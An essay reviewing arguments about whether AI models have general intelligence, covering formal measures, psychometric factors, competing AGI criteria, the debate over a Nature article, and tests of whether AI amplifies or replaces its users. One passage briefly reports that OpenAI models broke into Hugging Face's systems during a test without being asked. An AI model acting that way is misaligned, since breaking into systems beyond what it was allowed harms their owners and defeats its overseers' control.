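*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks suit that structure. Most of the problems that the no free lunch theorem averages over have no structure. A short program can print a million digits that follow a pattern, but there are so few short programs that fewer than one binary string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely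 an average over noise, which contains no pattern that a learner could have learned.

The theorem rules out a method that is better than every other at everything, but it has no bearing on AGI defined as human-level ability in the actual world. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks could devote almost no energy to each. This argument would be decisive if work on one task never helped with another, but learning to read helps a student learn both law and chemistry.

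### General and universal

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he argues that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says human brains and today's large AI models both qualify because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can do any calculation any other computer can.

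Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet. A laptop with nothing installed is an approximate Turing machine. It could run a program that translates Chinese, but it will never find that program by itself, and what people call intelligence has much more to do with finding the program than with being able to run it. His remark about inventing chess is better evidence. Chess, calculus and aircraft are far removed from anything that helped hunter-gatherers, so human ability must extend well past the tasks that shaped it, even if it falls far short of universal.

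Universal intelligence has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, either a person or a machine. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

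Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. This weighting is how the measure avoids the No Free Lunch theorem. If each row of the berry table is an environment, and "all three are safe" takes a 2-bit program while each of the other possibilities takes 4 bits, the weights are 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16. The simple pattern therefore has four times the weight of each of the others. An agent that learns from experience and guesses that B and C are safe like A now scores (4 × 100 + 50 + 50 + 0)/7, or 71 per cent, while one that guesses both are poisonous scores 29 per cent.

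But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language where "the first is safe and the rest are poisonous" takes 2 bits and everything else takes 4, the two scores swap. Notes from the Circus recounts that Hutter and Jan Leike proved something similar for the full measure in 2015. In one language, the agent that the theory treats as perfect scores close to the minimum. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some language puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. No one has found a principled way to choose the language.

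Nobody can work out an agent's exact score, also because no program can calculate K for every environment. The measure weights environments by simplicity, which is a poor guide to importance. If simulating a hospital ward takes a thousand bits more than simulating a simple game, success on the ward counts for less by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000. Yet most people would learn more about an agent's intelligence from the ward.

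The measure still answers the charge that generality is incoherent, because it gives an exact sense in which one agent can be more general than another without being equally good at everything. But the mathematics doesn't determine which problems should count for more. People have to decide that, and Goldfeder and colleagues would have to do so before they could measure how fast a system learns "useful" tasks.

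### One factor in many scores

Psychologists have a different kind of evidence for general intelligence, the positive correlations between mental test scores on which the g factor is based. Charles Spearman noticed them among children in 1904, and later researchers have kept finding them. They use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations. If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, for instance, a single weighted total can capture (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58 per cent, of the variation in the scores.

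AI models' test scores show a similar pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that a factor they called "artificial general ability" accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation across tests, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten widely used tests and finds that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. Epoch AI's index relies on this pattern to combine many tests into one score.

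The pattern has exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor again fits the scores of 19 models on five tests, but scores on HumanEval, a programming test, are almost unrelated to scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. Their correlation is 0.04, though it may rest on very few models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, but notes that a model with good common sense may do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs. That looks like a small trade-off of the kind Gopnik describes.

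A strong common factor across people is compatible with trade-offs within each person. Rich households tend to spend more than poor ones on both cars and holidays, so the two kinds of spending rise together across households, even though any one household that spends more on its car has less left for holidays. Similarly, Gopnik can be right that exploring competes with exploiting in each mind, even though people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. She also argues that IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school, and that exploration doesn't help much with that.

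The example also shows why a common factor across many models does not prove that any of them has a single general ability. For models, the counterpart of income is their developers' resources. A company with more computing power, better data and more skilled staff will tend to improve its model at everything at once, so a common factor would appear even if each model were a collection of hundreds of unrelated skills. Size alone can't explain the factor, since the number of parameters accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in it in Ilić and Gignac's analysis, but models also differ in their data and training methods.

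Overlapping tests would have a similar effect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In people, abilities may also help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that such mutual help can produce Spearman's pattern without any underlying general ability.

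Correlations between models are the wrong evidence for a general ability inside a model, though such an ability may still exist. A better test would be to train a single model on one skill, such as finding faults in programs, and see whether it also got better at finding faults in legal arguments.

### Whether intelligence is an amount

Even a real common factor might not be a quantity. Notes from the Circus draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones. Length meets this test, since two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. An IQ score only places a person relative to the average of a reference group, which is set at 100, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

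In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that there is even a ranking. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against one another. If one reasonable formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as reasonable will give a very different score.

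They are right about systems with very different strengths, but some comparisons need no weights. If one model does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, it ranks higher under any weighting. New models often compare in roughly this way with the ones they replace, which is why people can agree that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-4. But Astra and a good family doctor can each do things the other can't, so which is more capable depends on what the person comparing them cares about. Calling a system "human-level" requires this second kind of comparison, which is a problem for the threshold view. Its defenders can avoid the problem by naming a job, as Aschenbrenner does with AI research, but then they are forecasting success at that job.

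### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning that it will combine superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any person would have, sometimes within one subject. They expect this because AI systems reach their results by different methods from people, and so fail in different places.

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program gives it an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that the programs had learned nothing about the objects in the pictures. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features that people can't see in the images. The mistakes came from an unfamiliar way of recognising things. People have such weaknesses too. Someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion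 are the same length still sees one as longer, and no one concludes from this that she lacks general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two are built differently, but the difference doesn't guarantee this. A pocket calculator is built very differently from a brain, yet people have no advantage over it in arithmetic. A difference in method is a reason to expect people and machines to make different mistakes while both still make them, but it doesn't mean that the machine will always make some.

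Their advice about evidence holds up better. Bizarre failures at one or a few tasks do not show that a system lacks general intelligence. A high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show broad ability either, which is similar to Mitchell's warning about exams. Both warnings are about narrow evidence. A system that failed at most things people tried would still count as unintelligent, and strong results across dozens of unrelated tests are much better evidence of broad ability than one IQ score.

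GPT-6.2 Astra fits the description well. According to user reports that Mowshowitz collected, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what people want. Its misreading of a request doesn't prove that the solutions were some kind of trick. We also can't infer from the solutions that it will understand the next request, and the only way to find out is to test it on requests.

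## Which criteria show that a system has general capacity

Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on requests would show how well it understands them. To conclude that a system has general capacity, someone also has to decide which other tasks count, how well the system must do them, and whether it matters how it acquired its skills. The leading criteria differ so much on these points that the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

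### Jobs, levels and test batteries

OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence by how much paid work a system can do better than people on its own. This criterion is useful for predicting wages, but which work is valuable changes with technology. Around 1800 most people worked on the land, so a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters would have come close to meeting the definition, even though it could not read.

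In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it performs well. The scale measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels: a Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Emerging systems rank below Competent ones.

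To be an AGI at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that outperforms 95 per cent of skilled adults at forty tasks out of a hundred, but only 30 per cent of them at the other sixty, is an expert at the forty but only an Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues gave the models of about 2024 that same rating. Competent AGI is closest to what most people mean by AGI, according to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024). The scale has many grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades of breadth, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

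A third approach adapts psychologists' tests of human abilities to AI models. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They sort the tests into ten parts, each worth 10 per cent of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from a widely used theory of human abilities. One version of that theory has sixteen broad abilities, and the tests leave out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

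GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. As of August 2026, the battery's website listed no later model. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because they kept nothing they had learned after a session ended. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot store long-term memories can be called generally intelligent, when equal weighting deducts only ten points for this.

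Averaging also hides failures within each part. For memory retrieval, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding made-up answers. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, the ordinary average is 40. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so drops sharply if any score is near zero, gives 0.3. The psychological theory doesn't determine which average is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about the whole battery of tests. The theory behind the battery is older than today's AI and wasn't designed to judge AI, but the people who apply it still choose how to adapt the tests and weight the parts.

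*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social understanding, and reporting the percentage of people it outperforms on each, rather than a single total. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, have so far published profiles only for three imaginary systems, and they say that good tests of several of these faculties don't yet exist.

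### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

All of these criteria measure what a system can do when someone tests it. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program with a library of openings, for example, plays them perfectly without having worked them out. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he measures it with three quantities.

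*Priors* are what the system already has when it starts on a task. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the training examples give away. Leaving out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and courses of training, the score on one task is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

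and a system's intelligence is its average score over some range of tasks. Chollet measures all three quantities as fractions of the shortest program that would solve the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long and the examples give away 400 of them, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One learner starts with 100 of the bits and takes in 300 more, and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. Another starts with 500 bits and has to go over the examples so often that it receives 700 bits of information, counting repeats. It scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7), or 0.5. Both end up equally good at the task, but the first learner is three times as intelligent by this measure.

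Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. A large model's score is even harder to calculate because its priors include whatever it kept from trillions of words of text. Chollet therefore designed the first ARC test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, to need only priors that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object or counting, and to give a few examples of each puzzle. This limits how much skill a developer can give a system through built-in knowledge or practice, though a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles.

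### What the tool view asks for

People who regard the models as tools look for three abilities that Farrell and colleagues think agents have and large models lack. The first is tracking the truth, which means that a system's reports change when the facts change but not when someone merely rewords the question. The other two are revising a model of the world as evidence comes in and forming new goals. Will Conner, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, similarly finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations, and adapt as it pursues them.

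The table applies all these criteria to four cases. The adult in the table has no books, phone or computer. Some entries for GPT-6 Astra are estimates from its results on related tests.

| Criterion | Calculator | Library catalogue | Adult without tools | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most paid work, on its own (OpenAI's charter) | No | No | No | Not so far |
| Matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks (Morris) | No | No | Probably not | Yes in mathematics, unclear for most tasks |
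| Matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks) | No | No | Yes, if well educated | Unclear; GPT-5 scored 57 per cent |
| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | No | No | Yes | Learns unfamiliar games, at an unknown cost in priors |
| Tracks the truth | Only about sums | Only if librarians update it | Yes, with lapses | Yes where it can run a check, otherwise unreliably |
| Revises a model of the world | No | No | Yes | Within a task |
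| Forms new goals | No | No | Yes | New steps towards goals that people set |

Neither the calculator nor the catalogue is generally intelligent by any of these criteria. The catalogue, for example, goes on listing a stolen book until a librarian notices. The criteria give different results for the adult, which is odd for definitions of human-level ability. Nobody meets the criterion of outperforming other people at most kinds of work, and without a computer the adult could not do most office jobs at all. Morris's scale is nearly as strict, since hardly anyone is as good as the median professional at translation, accountancy and programming. These two criteria compare one system with a whole society's division of labour, while the battery and the tool view compare it with one person.

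Whether GPT-6 Astra has general capacity depends mostly on whether general intelligence requires lasting memory and independent goals. Its mathematics is far better than most people's, which is consistent with every criterion in the table. The last row is also the hardest to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Nobody had asked them to do this, but they did it in pursuit of an objective that people had given them. This suggests that they formed a plan, but not that they chose their own goal.

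### The claim that it has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. Their article appeared in *Nature* in February, seven months before GPT-6 Astra. Two of the four authors, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers. Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen works on both linguistics and computer science. Their argument runs roughly like this:

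1. A system has general intelligence if it has enough breadth and depth of ability, judged against clear cases such as individual people.
2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
3. A fair comparison applies the same standard to machines.
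4. Current language models provide as much evidence of this kind as people do, or more.

The second step is an inference to the best explanation. If a new colleague drafts a sound contract, corrects your statistics and understands your jokes, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, since luck or memorised answers would hardly explain all three. Chen and colleagues think the same inference now works for language models.

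They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at international olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any human reaches the third.

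Much of the article concerns what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because nobody has either. It doesn't require a body, and the article gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor does it require independent goals, since an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Critics object that models need far more data than children do, but the article replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year.

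The chess example directly contradicts Chollet. The two masters play equally well, so they are equally intelligent if "intelligent" means being good at chess. But someone who needed one of them to learn a new game quickly would pick the one who learned chess in a year. Chen and colleagues are right that slow learning doesn't cancel a skill, but it weakens the inference from that skill to others, and general intelligence is supposed to support that inference.

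They also start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that they then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that need a body, even though their own definition is based on human tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same human standard, yet they gave GPT-5 only 57 per cent, partly because it can't retain new information from one day to the next, as an adult can with a colleague's name. The two groups have much the same evidence but reach different conclusions because they count different abilities as inessential. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post on the article, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

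### Approximation and intelligence

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking a good statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so success at a test doesn't show that the process that produced it will work elsewhere.

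Their best evidence comes from cases in which models gave the right answer for the wrong reason. On medical questions, models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but slight changes to the questions made their answers unstable. In another study, people and models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even if the prompt described the matter as uncertain.

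The word "approximation" adds little to this, because a statistical approximation of addition that got every sum right, including sums nobody had ever written down, would be able to add. The important question is how well a model handles cases unlike those in its training. Critics often say that models can interpolate between known cases but can't extrapolate beyond them. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, points out that this distinction is hard to apply, because a model represents text with so many variables that virtually any new input lies outside the region its training examples cover. So the medical results are good evidence against the models that produced them, and against reading much into a single score, but they don't show that statistical learning can't reach intelligence.

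Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that their opponents have redefined it, some by economic output. Goertzel did stress flexibility. But Gubrud, who used the term first, required AGI both to have a brain-like ability to reason with general knowledge and to be usable wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind, so the interest in replacing people at work is as old as the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. If that is right, it might show that models lack general ability, or only that firms change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to.

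### Black boxes and wax fruit

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing AI models with people. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. Vannacci says that only people are black boxes. We attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next fragment of text. He thinks this explains the models' behaviour without reference to understanding, so to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

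No machine could pass that test unless it did something its own workings didn't cause. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and it would be strange to conclude from that explanation that nobody had ever been intelligent. The engineers also know less than the letter suggests. They know how the network was trained, but that doesn't tell them what procedures it now uses, just as knowing that evolution favours survival doesn't tell a biologist how an eye works. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says "we do not understand why we were successful."

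The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better version of the objection. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough if she knows that many people make wax apples and that the shop has some. Likewise, an answer that would be good evidence of intelligence from an unaided person is weaker evidence from a machine trained on human answers. Maudlin adds that a huge table of ready-made replies could in principle pass any typed test, though nobody would call the table intelligent.

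This seems right, and it refutes the idea that a fair comparison must treat the same answer as equal evidence whoever gives it. But the shopper can cut the apple open, and researchers can do something similar with a model by looking for the steps that lead to its answers and interfering with them. They also know that the model is not a table of ready-made replies, because a table covering every possible conversation would be larger than the visible universe, and a model fits on a few computers. Maudlin rightly says that size is beside his conceptual point, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a real model is doing.

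### Fool's gold

Feser thinks that Chen and colleagues never say what intelligence is, because they define it by success at cognitive tasks, and "cognitive" usually means "requiring intelligence". Someone who defined gold as a yellow metal could "prove" that pyrite was gold, and he thinks that defining intelligence by mathematics, language and science similarly counts imitations as intelligent. In his view, these abilities follow from intelligence as clearness follows from being water, but the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

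Feser compares AI models with stage magicians. However convincing Penn and Teller become, everyone knows that they aren't doing magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. He agrees with Searle about computers and symbols, so he thinks that better programs only produce better simulations.

The example of gold supports his opponents' case more than his own. Prospectors mistook pyrite for gold because the two look alike, but pyrite is brittle and much lighter for its size, so they could tell them apart with a hammer and a set of scales. If imitation intelligence differs from real intelligence in a similar way, a hard enough test should reveal the difference. If it passes every test, the comparison no longer shows what it lacks. Although a simulated storm makes nobody wet, some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated proof, for example, is a proof if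 each step follows.

Feser does cite behaviour when it supports his view. He says that people can often trip models up, and that this reveals the models' lack of understanding. When developers fix such a mistake, he counts the result as "a more convincing simulation". He can consistently hold that the nature of computers rules out understanding whatever they do, but then their mistakes are not evidence for that view. One of his readers asked whether there was anything specific that computers will never do because it requires intelligence. If Feser names something, his view can be tested, but otherwise it has no bearing on when a machine will be able to do a lawyer's work.

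### Teaching to the test

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that the AI industry has designed systems to meet the tests philosophers proposed. Turing proposed fluent conversation as a sign of thought, and developers then trained machines to converse fluently. Salvaggio calls it circular to judge a system by the tests that guided its design. He would say that a model behaves as if it knew the law, but not that it knows the law, because knowing implies more, including caring whether what it says is true.

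This charge is very strong against the lowest tier of evidence. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the real participants for people. Since a machine cannot be more human than a person, the judges must have been responding to something else, such as an easy manner. Training models on people's ratings of their answers partly trains them to make that sort of impression.

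The charge of circularity is weaker where something other than a person's impression decides whether an answer is right. Salvaggio himself says that "code runs or doesn't run", and that a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can. Schools also teach what they later examine, so they usually set questions that pupils haven't seen. Burnell and colleagues want the same for AI, with private questions and an independent body to check the results. New questions would answer the charge for programming or mathematics, but would help less with work such as comforting someone or reporting what happened at a protest, where the value of the words depends partly on who is speaking and what they have seen.

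After these four objections, the claim in *Nature* looks half right. Chen and colleagues show that most of the usual reasons for denying that a model is intelligent would also disqualify people. But their expert tier rests largely on olympiads and exam-like problems, where a machine's success is least informative about what else it can do. They needed a way to infer from a system's results on some tasks how it would do on the rest.

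### From success to ability

Linguists call the capacity behind a performance "competence", and a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still has it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this idea to machines in a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He argues that a test must be fair to both people and machines before anyone concludes from different results that their abilities differ. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

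Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou studied images that look like television static to people but that a computer program confidently labels as, say, an armadillo. In the original comparison, the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while the people who called the images meaningless could say anything. When Zhou and Firestone gave people some of the labels and asked them to guess which one the program had chosen, people did much better than chance. Their interpretations were closer to the program's labels than the original comparison suggested.

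The rule also helps prevent hasty verdicts about models. According to a contributor to Leiter Reports, the economist Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The contributor blamed the models' lack of experience of the world. Another replied that developers have often trained a system's image-handling parts separately and joined them to the language model afterwards. Before concluding that a model doesn't know where a possum's ears are, a tester should ask it in words. If it answers correctly, it has the knowledge but can't yet use it in a drawing.

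Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and outside tools. This is a good default, but Firestone's examples show that identical conditions can still be unfair. A person can follow a written instruction to "look again", but a model that receives an image only once may be unable to.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. Models may not try in the ordinary sense, so something else has to play that part, such as instructions or examples that set the model to the task. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, because she would play well if she woke up and sat down to it. Similarly, a model can do a kind of sum if it reliably gets such sums right when allowed to write out the steps, even if it fails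 when told to answer in one word. A single result proves little, since a success may be luck and a failure may be due to poor instructions or examples.

This account explains much of what good testers already do, and it doesn't require anyone to settle whether the model understands. Testers still have to decide how much help counts as setting the model to a task rather than teaching it the task. A clear instruction surely counts as setting it, but if a developer first trains the model on ten thousand solved examples, it is more natural to say that she taught it. Testers also have to decide how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. Reasonable standards differ on whether an agent that finishes a four-hour job half the time has the ability.

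General capacity is harder to establish than any single ability, because it covers tasks that nobody has tried. Sampling helps. Suppose testers list thousands of office tasks, draw sixty at random, and find that a model completes all sixty. If its true success rate on the list were 95 per cent or lower, that would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is higher. But this result applies only to the tasks on the list, in the proportions listed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that success never shows more than competence on a particular mix of tasks. The same is true of people, though. Nobody has tested a surgeon on every possible emergency, but hospitals still have good reason to trust one who has coped with many different emergencies, including some that were new to her.

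### What could count against each criterion

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro imagines models improving until they match human experts at unfamiliar problems. He asks people who say that models only imitate intelligence at what point they would admit that it was no longer imitation. He wants a testable answer that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and he wants sceptics to commit to it before the results come in.

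Vannacci's criterion fails because people couldn't meet it once scientists understood the brain. Feser could reply that he is making a conceptual point and doesn't need to provide a test, just as nobody needs a survey to know that bachelors are unmarried. That position is coherent, but many philosophers disagree with his claim about computers, whereas people rarely disagree about whether bachelors are unmarried.

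The tool view does better, at least in part, because some of its criteria can be tested. We can check whether a model's confidence falls when the evidence gets weaker, as people's did in the study of news sources, and whether it changes its mind for good reasons. A model could meet these criteria, and a critic would then have to give up part of the case. But nobody has described a test that would distinguish a model's own new goal from a step towards someone else's.

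Gary Marcus, who co-wrote both the reply on approximation and the battery, committed himself in advance to ten requirements, which he set out for a bet. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to these requirements. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten look more like superintelligence. The requirements at least give readers something definite to check, but if few people could meet them, they do not satisfy Gilestro's demand for a single standard.

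Gilestro aims his question at sceptics, but believers should answer it too. Chen and colleagues consider the objections that models invent facts, learn slowly and lack goals. They reply that people also misremember, that some chess masters are slow learners too, and that an oracle has no goals either. Each reply is reasonable, but the replies together make it hard to say which failure would count against their view. Chen and colleagues could answer that they would be wrong if a model did well in examinations but failed at ordinary problems of an unfamiliar kind, and they should specify which problems.

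A criterion also fails if a system can meet it without having general capacity. If a model got full marks on the battery and still couldn't do a secretary's job, the battery would be a poor measure of general capacity. METR said in 2025 that models with impressive scores could not reliably do an assistant's work, which was similar evidence against the tests of the time. The criterion in OpenAI's charter avoids this problem because it measures the work directly, but for the same reason it can't be used to predict whether a system will succeed at work it hasn't done.

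The most informative tests are those in which imitation and understanding lead to different results. Gilestro describes a test in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. The demonstrator always rolled one of the more distant balls. When the observers were alone, they rolled the nearest ball, which they wouldn't have chosen if they were only copying. A tester can do something similar with a model by asking it to diagnose an X-ray, then asking again without the X-ray. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the model didn't get it from the X-ray.

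## Whether the capacity lies in the model, the software around it or the user

Researchers can also keep the model fixed, give it to people of different ability, and compare what they produce. If the model amplifies its user's ability, the output will rise with that ability and fall to nothing if the user has none. A model that substitutes for that ability will produce much the same output whoever uses it.

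### A test for amplifiers

Suppose three people translate business letters for an hour and get a point for each correct sentence. Working alone, they score 20, 40 and 60. They then translate similar letters with the help of three AI systems, and each system also tries the job by itself.

| | Weakest translator | Middle translator | Strongest translator | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 40 | 60 | |
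| With system A | 40 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| With system B | 85 | 86 | 87 | 84 |
| With system C | 50 | 70 | 90 | 30 |

System A does nothing by itself and doubles whatever its user can do, so it is an amplifier. System B is a substitute, because it does nearly all the work and it barely matters who is using it. System C gives everyone 30 extra points. It replaces part of the work but leaves the gaps between the translators as wide as before. All three fit the same formula:

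assisted score = c + m × unaided score

Here c is the score someone with no ability would get with the system's help, and m is how much each point of the user's ability adds to the score. For system A, c is 0 and m is 2. For system B, c is 84 and m is 0.05, and for system C, c is 30 and m is 1. The most informative person to test is someone who can't translate at all, since she would score 0 with system A and 84 with system B.

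Reporting only averages could easily hide the difference. The translators average 40 points alone, 80 with system A and 86 with system B, so both systems seem to roughly double people's scores. The maximum score must also be high enough not to limit the strongest translators. If the letters had contained only 90 sentences, the strongest translator could not have reached 120, and system A would have looked less like an amplifier than it is.

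This test doesn't measure whether a system depends on the people whose work trained it. System B may need no help from its user and still have learned everything it does from millions of human translations. To study that dependence, researchers would have to change the training data, for example by retraining the model without any translated letters. A result like system B's would count against the simpler claim that the ability always comes from the user. It would not refute Farrell and colleagues' thesis that models are a cultural technology, because that thesis mainly concerns the people who wrote the text.

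### People, machines and both together

The largest collections of evidence compare group averages. In such comparisons, MIT Sloan distinguishes augmentation, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, in which they also do better than the AI alone. An experiment has to test the AI by itself to detect synergy. This condition also best separates amplifiers from substitutes, because a pure amplifier would score nothing without a user.

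*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

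In one of the cases where combining people and AI helped, people correctly identified the birds in 81 per cent of pictures, the AI in 73 per cent, and the two together in 90 per cent. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95 per cent of the pictures. So to reach 90 per cent, people must usually have known when to trust the AI. Malone's explanation is that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at judging whose answer to accept.

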